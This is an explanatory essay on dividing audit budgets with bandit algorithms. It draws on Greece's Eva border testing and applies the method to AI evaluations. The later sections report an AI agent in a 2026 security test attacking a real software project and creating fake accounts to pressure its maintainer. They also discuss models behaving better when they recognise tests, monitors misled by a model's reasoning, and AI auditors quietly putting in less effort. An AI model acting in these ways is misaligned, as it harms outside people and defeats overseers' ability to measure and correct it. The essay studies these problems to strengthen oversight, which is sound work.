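Splitting the audits evenly finds almost three times as many failures as dividing them in proportion to use, with almost no loss of precision. Moving another 400 audits to A finds 72 more failures but more than doubles the error. Moving 90 more finds only 16 extra failures and triples that larger error.

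A team could also allocate 500 audits in proportion to use and let UCB1 allocate the other 500. It would find about 101 failures, and a failure rate estimated from only the first 500 audits would have a standard error of 0.82 percentage points. The even split finds more failures and gives a smaller standard error here because there are only two categories and the worse one is rare in ordinary use. With many categories, most of which seldom fail, an even split would waste many audits, and UCB1 would help more by learning where the failures are.

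Random audits can also affect behaviour. Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of their model but note that people who know they will never be audited may stop complying. Adaptive Bin Sampling gives every taxpayer at least a small chance of being audited.

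## How Greece allocated scarce border tests as risks changed

The IRS plans its audits a year at a time, but the share of travellers carrying a virus can change within days. In summer 2020, Greece reopened to tourists without enough COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed Eva and ran it with the Greek government, as they describe in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021).

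Eva covered all 40 points of entry. Each day in August and September, it processed forms from about 41,800 households and assigned about 5,300 tests, enough for roughly 17% of arriving households. Laboratories returned results after 24 to 48 hours. About two tests in 1,000 were positive.

Allocating the tests is a bandit problem in which each group of travellers is an arm and each infected traveller found is a reward. Eva also had to keep its estimates current for groups that looked safe, because the government used those estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure.

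### Grouping travellers and estimating their risk

Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its origin and one member's age and gender. Eva began with one type of traveller per country. Once a week, it used a regression that keeps only the strongest predictors to find regions, ages or genders whose results differed from the rest of their country. If Madrid's results differed, for example, Eva would split Spain into Madrid and everywhere else. The regression never found differences by age or gender, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

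The simplest estimate of a type's infection rate is the share of its recent tests that were positive. With so few infections, this was worse than useless. On 1 September its typical error was about 1.8 percentage points, and guessing zero for every country would have been more accurate. Eva therefore pulled each type's rate toward the average of similar types:

estimated rate = (positives + S × average rate) / (tests + S)

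Eva calculated S from how much the rates varied between types. Suppose S is 200 and the average rate is 0.2%. A type with one positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2%, but its estimate is 1.4/250, or 0.56%. After thousands of tests, the estimate would depend mostly on the type's own results, but with few tests the formula can hide an unusually risky type, as Zhu and Qiu's rule can.

### How old results mislead UCB

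Eva used only 14 days of results and discarded anything more than 16 days old. Plain UCB1 uses all past results, so it can keep testing for a problem that no longer exists.

Suppose a team has run 800 tests with UCB1. Category A, invented citations, failed 60% of the time and received about 775 tests. Category C, unauthorised deletion of files, passed all 25 of its tests. The developer then releases a new version that never invents citations but deletes files without permission in 20% of tests. If the observed failure rates match the true ones, the next 200 tests divide roughly as follows:

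| Rule | Tests of A | Tests of C | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 with all results | 171 | 29 | 6 |
| UCB with the last 200 results | 70 | 130 | 26 |
| UCB1 restarted at the update | 49 | 151 | 30 |

The 465 old failures in category A keep its average failure rate at 49%, even after 171 clean tests. If the team kept using UCB1 for 1,000 tests after the update, category C would get only about 270 of them.

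UCB1 can react quickly when a seldom-tested category becomes much worse than all the others, because a few failures can raise that category's index. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) reports both fast and slow reactions in a simulation with three arms and 10,000 plays. One arm's success rate rose from 40% to 90% after 3,000 plays and fell back after 5,000. UCB1 found the improved arm very quickly, but after the second change it took a very long time to return to the arm that was now best.

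*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) constructs a case in which UCB1 misses even a large rise. A version of this case could have two categories and 1,000 tests, with no failures in the first 200 tests (100 per category). After an update, every test of the first category finds a failure of severity 1, and every test of the second finds one of severity 0.38. The two indices are equal when the update arrives, so chance decides which category is tested next. If it is the second, its new failures keep its index above the first category's, and it receives all 800 remaining tests.

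### Windows, discounts and restarts

A sliding window removes old results after a fixed number of tests. Once the team has run at least τ tests, the index becomes

index of arm i = average over the last τ tests + √(2 ln τ / nᵢ)

where both the average and nᵢ count only tests of arm i within the window. Discounting reduces the weight of old results gradually. A result from s tests ago counts γˢ as much as a new one, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.9975, the value in Garivier and Moulines' simulation, a result from 1,000 tests ago has about 8% of its original weight. Both methods found the changes there much sooner than UCB1. A restart clears the whole record, either on a known date or when a statistical check detects a change.

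The right window length depends on how often the system changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ), where T is the total number of tests and Υ is the number of changes. For 1,000 tests and two changes, this gives a window of about 118 tests. But such a short window makes rare failures even harder to rank. Even if one category received all 118 tests, its exploration bonus would be 0.28, so the rule could hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%.

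No window length avoids the problem entirely. With K arms and at most one change, Mendelson and Tadmor proved that the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB is at least

(1/20) × (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

unless this exceeds T/20, in which case the minimum is T/20. A short window keeps discarding useful evidence, while a long one keeps misleading evidence. For ten categories and 1,000 tests the minimum is only about 20 missed failures, but it grows faster with T than the worst-case regret of Exp3.S, a version of Exp3 adapted to changing payoffs.

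Eva's window also made it slower to respond to changes in infection rates. Suppose a country's infection rate jumped from 0.1% to 0.5% and Eva tested the same number of its travellers each day. A week later, only five of the 14 days in the window would reflect the new rate, because the latest results would not be back yet. The raw average would be 0.24%, less than half the true rate. Bastani and colleagues chose to discard old data rather than give it less weight because infection rates could change abruptly.

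### Assigning thousands of tests before any result

UCB1 assumes that each result arrives before the next choice. Eva had to assign a whole day's tests in the morning, when up to two days of earlier results were still outstanding. Without new results, UCB1's indices would barely change, so the traveller type with the highest index would keep receiving tests until no travellers of that type were left.

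Eva ranked types by an optimistic Gittins index, which serves the same purpose as a UCB index. Imagine an alternative group with a known infection rate λ. The index of a type is the value of λ at which testing that group is exactly as good as testing the type once, learning its true rate, and then testing whichever of the two is better:

λ = (1 − γ) × estimated rate + γ × expected value of max(true rate, λ)

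Here γ is the weight given to the future. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely and γ is 0.9, the estimated rate is 0.5 and the index is about 0.76. As the evidence grows, the index moves toward the estimated rate. (In the formula that Bastani and colleagues print, the last term contains the chance that the true rate is above λ, but the derivation requires the chance that it is below.)

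To deal with the delay, Eva updated a type's record with the expected result as soon as it assigned a test. For a type with an estimated infection rate of 0.2%, each pending test added 0.002 to the count of positives and 0.998 to the count of negatives. This left the estimate unchanged but made it more certain, so the index fell and other types could receive the next tests.

In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues compared the allocations with and without these updates for 1 September 2020. One type of traveller had an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 and another had 0.54. Without the updates, the algorithm would have tested about 30% of the riskier type and more than half of the safer one. With them, it would have tested nearly all of the riskier type and very few of the safer one.

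The same idea works with UCB1. In the earlier example with three categories, A had failed 12 of 60 tests, B 3 of 30 and C 0 of 10. If the team had to assign the next 100 tests at once, plain UCB1 would give them all to C. If the team instead counted each test as soon as it was assigned and left the averages unchanged, UCB1 would give about 42 to A, 29 to B and 29 to C.

Eva also had to stay within the testing capacity of each airport, seaport and land crossing. When a traveler type had the highest index, Eva assigned the test at the point of entry with the most tests left, which saved capacity at small points of entry for rarer types. *Non-stationary Delayed Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Causally Related Rewards* (2023) also deals with changing payoffs and delayed results. It adds the effect of infections in one region on another and tests the method on recorded COVID-19 data from Italy.

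### Infections caught, compared with other policies

The table shows how many infected travellers other policies would have found, as a share of those that Eva found. The last three policies test travellers roughly in proportion to publicly available figures for their country of origin.

| Policy | August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Cases per person | 69.0% | 91.5% |
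| Deaths per person | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Share of tests that were positive | 79.7% | 87.1% |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the policies based on public figures. Its advantage shrank in October, when there were fewer travellers and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. The percentages behind these comparisons each have a standard deviation of about 9 to 12 points, so Eva's October advantage over the policies based on public figures could be due to chance.

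Bastani and colleagues estimated how these other policies would have performed, since none was run at the border. They used inverse-probability weighting, the same method that corrects tax audit data for targeted selection. Suppose 1,000 travellers of one type arrived, and Eva tested 600 and found six infections. A policy that tested 17% of the 1,000 would have found about 6 × 0.17/0.60, or 1.7. Adding these estimates over all types and days gives the total infections the policy would have found.

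There are good reasons to trust this calculation. Eva chose travellers at random within each type, so those tested were representative of the others. It also fixed the number of tests before the day's results came in, which avoids the bias from stopping after a run of negative results. The method works even if Eva's estimates of infection rates were wrong. Border guards tested another 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative, and Bastani and colleagues left these tests out of the calculation.

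Other parts of the calculation are less certain. Some travellers filled in a form but never came, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate how many of each type arrived. They also dropped the most extreme 2.5% of the weights to keep a few cases from dominating the result. For privacy reasons, they reported infections only as ratios, so readers can't tell from the published comparison how many infected travellers Eva found.

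The comparison also does not show how much exploration helped, because none of the other policies used Greece's own test results to choose whom to test. A better baseline would use the same 14 days of results but always test the traveller types with the highest estimated infection rates. About 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers this policy would not have chosen, which lowered the average estimated infection rate among all those tested by about 20%. The benefit would be finding new outbreaks sooner, but weighting Eva's results cannot measure this, because the simpler policy would have collected different data and made different choices later.

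Publicly reported figures poorly predicted infections among travellers. Bastani and colleagues trained models on them to identify countries where more than 0.5% of travellers were infected. The models scored between 0.504 and 0.523, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Allowing for fixed differences between countries raised the score to 0.622. However, the models were scored against Eva's own estimates, and errors in those would also lower the scores. Part of the problem was that a country's case numbers lagged behind infections among its travellers, most often by about nine days.

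### What a minimum rate of testing buys

A rule can react to a change in a category only if it tests that category. UCB1 tests a weaker category, or arm, only about ln T times in T tests, so the gaps between those tests grow. Garivier and Moulines proved that any rule that tests some arm this rarely can miss a change for a long time. If that arm becomes the best for a while, the regret can be at least of order T/ln T, compared with about ln T when nothing changes.

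Eva's target was at least 500 tests every 14 days for every type with enough arrivals. To meet this target, at the start of each day it multiplied the counts of positives and negatives behind each estimate by a factor, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. This made every estimate less certain and raised the index of types with few recent tests. Bastani and colleagues adjusted the factor from time to time to maintain the minimum.

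The team chose 500 as roughly the number of tests needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with high probability. "High probability" seems generous. If the team raised an alarm after two positives, it would catch a traveller type with a 0.5% rate 71% of the time and wrongly flag one with a 0.1% rate 9% of the time. An alarm after one positive would catch 92% of the riskier types but also flag 39% of the safer ones. Giving 500 tests to each of 148 types would have used Greece's entire testing capacity for two weeks, and travellers came from about 170 countries.

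An AI audit would face the same trade-off. Suppose a team has 500 tests a week and reserves 20 for each of ten categories, which uses 40% of the budget. If a category that never failed starts to fail 5% of the time, the reserved tests have a 64% chance of finding a failure within a week and a 95% chance within three weeks. If it starts to fail 0.5% of the time, reaching a 95% chance takes about 30 weeks. A weekly minimum therefore gives early warning of common failures but very little protection against rare ones. If the team draws the reserved tests at random within each category, it can also weight them to estimate the overall failure rate.

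### Which results to keep after an AI system changes

Greece could not know when infection rates would change, but an AI developer usually knows when it has retrained a model or given it a new tool. Auditors can therefore often restart their estimates from that date instead of waiting for old results to drop out of the window of recent data. How many old results they need to discard depends on what changed.

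| Change since the last audit | Old results |
|---|---|
| None in the model, its instructions, its tools or its use | Keep them all |
| The same kinds of request, in different proportions | Keep the failure rate for each category and recalculate the overall rate |
| A new kind of use | Keep results for existing uses and test the new one from the start |
| A new tool | Discard results for tasks where the system can use the tool, and recheck a sample of the others |
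| Retraining | Discard the failure rates but reuse the test cases |

If only the proportions of use change, evaluators can recalculate the overall failure rate without new tests. In the earlier example, category A made up 10% of use and failed 20% of the time, while category B made up 90% and failed 2% of the time, for an overall rate of 3.8%. If use shifts to half A and half B, the overall rate rises to 11%, although the system is no worse. This calculation works only if the requests within each category stay much the same. If people begin to use a coding assistant on hospital records instead of hobby projects, the old failure rate for "coding" may no longer apply.

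New tools are harder to deal with because each one can affect several kinds of failure. A model that could only suggest commands may have passed every test for unauthorised deletion because it couldn't delete anything. Once it can run commands, those passes are no evidence of safety. Results for invented citations might still hold, but adding a search tool could change those too. The team can estimate how many old passes still hold by rerunning a random sample of them. If all 100 tests in a sample pass again, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the old passes have become failures.

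After retraining, the old failures are still useful as test cases because they show where the previous version was weak. Their rates may no longer hold, since training can remove one failure and introduce another. A team that expects only small changes could borrow Eva's method and scale the old counts down instead of deleting them. With a factor of 0.1, 200 clean tests would count as 20. After 1,000 total tests, the scaling raises the category's UCB1 bonus from 0.26 to 0.83, so the category soon gets new tests. The factor is a guess about how much the retraining changed, and the team should revise it as new results arrive.

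The team does not always know when a change happens. Users find new purposes for a system, and a supplier may update a model without telling the auditors. A window or discount limits how long outdated results affect the team's choices, and the reserved tests provide the new results that reveal the change. If the team also records the model version, available tools and type of user for each test, it can discard only the results that the change affects.

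## What a 2026 security test showed about subjects that may recognise an audit

A language model can react to a test, because the test is part of the text it works from. Border testing in Greece, by contrast, did not cause the changes in travellers' infection rates over the summer. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the auditor records too few failures. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, shows how hard it is to tell whether this is happening.

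### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most severe case, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

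The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. A mistake in some of the instructions also ruled out the intended route to the data. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

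Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35%. That range applies only to these challenges, run with internet access, with the safeguards off and with a mistake in some of the instructions.

### Replaying the attack

Both organisations then replayed the worst run without internet access, using a language model to simulate the responses of websites and other tools. Each replay started from a chosen moment in the run, as in the search for failures in ACAS X.

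During a long task, an agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each even number of edits from zero to 16, for a total of 225 per model. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of the 2,250 replays. This figure includes replays in which the model only prepared a further attack.

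They also asked each model about the attack directly. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet with 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three in 25. The instruction clearly helped, but 25 replays are too few to establish how reliably it works, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate of continued attacks runs from about 3% to 31%.

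Anthropic's replays started at different points in the run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives these results:

| Start of the replay | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | The model's earlier reasoning notes that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
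| During the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | The record shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |

The warnings worked before the attack but had almost no effect once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" was responsible. Momentum could also explain why the edits made by Järviniemi and colleagues had so little effect, since their replays began when the model already had its malicious code ready. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's early edits altered the model's own reasoning, while Järviniemi and colleagues added facts to a summary.

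When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, for example, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although the year really was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning" that favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

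### Why these samples are neither cheap nor independent

To test whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% |
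| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% |

A single run could last 200 turns. Opus 4.8 reached its limit of one million tokens (short pieces of text) in 153 of its 200 runs, so those runs used more than 150 million tokens. The model's 8% result may be too low because the limit cut many runs short.

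A person or a model then has to review the results. After similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the first scan flagged. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 780 years of full-time work to review those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four serious incidents the company already knew of. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of them because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

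All 225 replays of a model also start from the same run. This is a good way to measure the effect of an edit in that situation, but it provides little more evidence than a single case about how the model behaves in other tasks. The 100 challenges are more varied, but each model repeated them two to five times. Opus 5.5 had no attempted deliveries in 300 runs, so the rule of three would put its rate below 1%. If repeats of the same challenge always gave the same result, the 300 runs would count as only 100, and the limit would be about 3%.

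### Better behaviour or better recognition

The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

A model that believes its targets are fake may attack more than it would in real use, while one that suspects a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended, may attack less. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overestimate how often it would attack in real use, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

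Mythos 5 raised the second possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. They also concluded from transcripts of the incident replays that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. This correlation may not be causal, since a more careful model might both notice the signs of a test and refuse to attack.

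Suppose Mythos 5.1 was no better than Mythos 5 and would attack 60% of the time if it did not recognise the test, but never if it did. Its attack rate would fall to 0.3% only if it recognised the test in more than 99% of its runs. The 0.3% represents one attack in 300 runs. If Mythos 5.1 had mentioned a test in 80% of those runs, the other 60 would have contained at most one attack, a rate of at most 1.7%, which is still far below 60%. So stated recognition can't account for the whole drop unless nearly every run mentioned a test.

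A model may recognise an audit without saying so. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, although it had raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted the idea, but the gap shows that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it can recognise.

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activations. In Anthropic's own behavioural audits, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading activations looked for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The share of transcripts with such signs was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that Anthropic gives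 little or no estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from older models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered how aware models were of being in an alignment test, and found that covert misbehaviour decreased when awareness was raised and increased when it was lowered. This supports the claim that recognising a test can improve behaviour, but it does not show how much of the difference between Mythos 5 and its successors comes from recognition. A comparable experiment would run the same 100 challenges in versions that are easier and harder to recognise as tests.

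Models' outputs also include false claims to be in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for ordinary internal use. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of a model's sessions are tests, and that the claim appears in 89% of tests and 0.76% of real sessions. Almost half of all such claims would then come from real sessions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim that nothing is real.

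### What happens to the failure rate when the subject reacts

Suppose a model fails in a share f of cases when it does not recognise a test, recognises a share r of the tests, and never fails in those. Then

observed failure rate = (1 − r) × f

An observed failure rate of 1% could come from a model that fails 1% of the time and never recognises a test, or from one that fails 20% of the time and recognises 95% of tests. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but does not help tell the two models apart.

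Recognition can also send the budget to the wrong category:

| Category | Failure rate in real use | Tests recognised | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

Category A is four times as bad in real use, but a rule that follows observed failures will direct more testing to B. The remedies for other kinds of misleading data don't work here. Discarding old results helps when failure rates drift, but the new results are misleading too. A second judge can catch the first judge's errors, but the first judge is right that the tests in A were clean. Weighting each result by how likely it was to be selected corrects for which cases the team chose, but not for a change in behaviour caused by the test.

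The observed rate therefore depends on the auditor's method as well as the model. The most useful change may be to make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from real tasks, or to review a random sample of finished ordinary work. Random review gives the model no test to recognise and no advance sign of which sessions someone will review.

### Randomised inspections

If the subject doesn't know which cases the auditor will inspect, but may know how often the auditor inspects each kind, game theorists call the problem an inspection game. Say there are two targets and one inspector. An attack causes a loss of 9 at the first target and 3 at the second, but no loss if the inspector is there. The subject knows how often the inspector visits each target and attacks the one where it expects to do more damage.

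| Inspector's plan | Expected loss if the subject attacks the first target | Expected loss if it attacks the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect the first | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Inspect each half the time | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Inspect the first 75% of the time | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

To find the best plan, let p be the chance of inspecting the first target. The expected loss is 9(1 − p) if the subject attacks the first target and 3p if it attacks the second. Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.75.

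This protection leads to a higher loss when the subject doesn't react to the plan. If the subject attacked each target half the time regardless, always inspecting the first would give an average loss of 1.5, compared with 2.25 under the 75% plan. The calculation assumes that inspections never miss an attack. If an inspection stops only half of the attacks, the best plan is to inspect the first target every time, which limits the average loss to 4.5. Randomising helps in this example only when inspections stop more than two-thirds of attacks.

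UCB offers no such protection because its next choice is predictable. In the earlier record of 100 tests, UCB1 would next have tested category C roughly 12 times in a row if C kept passing. A subject that knew the rule and the record could misbehave in A and B during those tests with no risk of being caught. In the game with two targets, a subject that can predict the inspector causes a loss of at least 3 in every round.

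Exp3, the algorithm that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recommend for a rigged casino, chooses at random. It keeps a running total of estimated losses Lᵢ for each option and picks option i with probability

pᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−ηLⱼ)

where η sets how quickly the probabilities change. After each round, the total for the chosen option rises by the loss divided by the probability of having chosen it. This is the same weighting that corrects tax audit data for the choice of cases. For a team looking for failures, a clean test is a loss of 1 and a failure a loss of 0. With three categories, 1,000 tests and the η that the theory recommends, about 0.027, each category starts at 33.3%. One clean test of A lowers its probability to 31.6%.

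Exp3's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses. With K options, losses between 0 and 1, and n rounds, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best single option by at most √(2nK ln K). Losses in the game with two targets go up to 9, so over 1,000 rounds the bound allows an extra loss of about 0.47 per round. Exp3 would therefore average a loss of at most about 2.72 per round, even against a subject that adapts, compared with 3 for always inspecting the first target. But the guarantee requires the inspector to find out after each round how much harm occurred, including at the uninspected target, and an AI auditor may never learn this.

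The guarantee for finding failures is weaker. With ten categories and 1,000 tests, it limits missed failures to about 215, which is not useful if failures are rare. It also compares Exp3 with the results each category would have given in the same rounds, so it doesn't account for how a different plan might have changed the subject's behaviour in later rounds. And choosing categories at random doesn't help with a model that recognises every test, whatever its category.

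### When a model can be treated as an opponent

Wildlife rangers have to divide their patrols over a large park, and poachers can see where they have been and react. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2020), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, predicted where poachers would set snares and tested the predictions in the field in Uganda and Cambodia, with promising results. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) planned patrols with a bandit algorithm that balances known hotspots against areas that rangers seldom visit. It treats the payoffs as random draws from fixed distributions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that patrols deter poachers and so change what they do later.

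A language model resembles a poacher in this sense only if it can tell something about the inspections, has a reason to avoid them, and changes its behaviour as a result. The evidence from Mythos 5 doesn't fit this comparison well. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was probably biased toward completing the task, and it rarely mentioned an alignment test. It also continued its attack after reading in the record that real people were at risk. If a model makes no effort to hide a failure, auditors can find it without game theory.

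A model that starts each session without memory can't learn from experience how often auditors inspect it, but its training data or current task could still reveal something about their methods. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an agent inside a sandbox, a closed test environment, identified the institute by name and worked out some of its research activities, despite initial countermeasures.

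Training can produce a similar effect even if the model has no strategy. Suppose a developer audits category A every week and retrains the model on each failure found there, but never audits B. After several rounds, most of the remaining failures will be in B, as if the model had moved them there to avoid inspection. Regular random audits of both categories would protect against this, whether or not the model recognises audits.

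Penalties also work differently for a language model than for a person. A person who gains g from breaking a rule and loses P when caught should be deterred if the chance of an inspection is above g/(g + P). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, inspecting just over 10% of cases is enough. This calculation suits a taxpayer who fears a fine, but it is unclear what would count as a penalty for a language model, or whether the prospect of retraining would affect what it does in a session. An auditor should therefore not assume that occasional inspections will deter failures in uninspected cases.

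### Letting a model direct or perform the audits

Because people can't read millions of transcripts, AI models already do much of the auditing. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5 ran the simulated challenges and classified the results, and was also one of the models tested. Its mistakes could therefore affect the tests, the verdicts and its own score, though this does not make the results wrong.

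A model that performs audits might also put less effort into some of them without saying so. UK AISI warns that models which misbehave while doing safety research could make later models less safe, possibly in ways that are hard to detect.

Uneven effort could also change which category looks worst. Suppose category A fails in 6% of cases and category B in 5%. An AI auditor finds every failure in B but puts less effort into A and finds only 10 of every 16 failures there. The recorded rates would be 3.75% for A and 5% for B, and a bandit rule would move tests away from A. Nobody could detect the error from the record alone, because a missed failure looks the same as a clean result.

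In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. Open refusals are easier to deal with than sabotage because the team can give the task to someone else.

An AI auditor may also be misled by a model's explanation of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checks actions against the task's written limits, without relying on the model's explanation, would be less vulnerable to this error.

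After these incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The institute is sharing its transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside check on the July incident.

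A rule for dividing tests can only use recorded failures, so outside auditors will put their effort in the wrong places if monitoring misses failures or a developer withholds examples. For the same reason, a team should not let one model both choose the cases and judge them. A model can suggest categories and write tests, while an ordinary program picks some of the cases at random and sends them to people for review.

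The team can also check an AI auditor by hiding known failures among its cases. If the auditor finds all 20 planted failures, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of failures like them. If it misses six in every 16 failures in category A, as in the example above, planting seven there would reveal at least one miss 96% of the time. But the auditor might recognise the planted cases and check them more carefully than the rest, so they too need to look like ordinary work.
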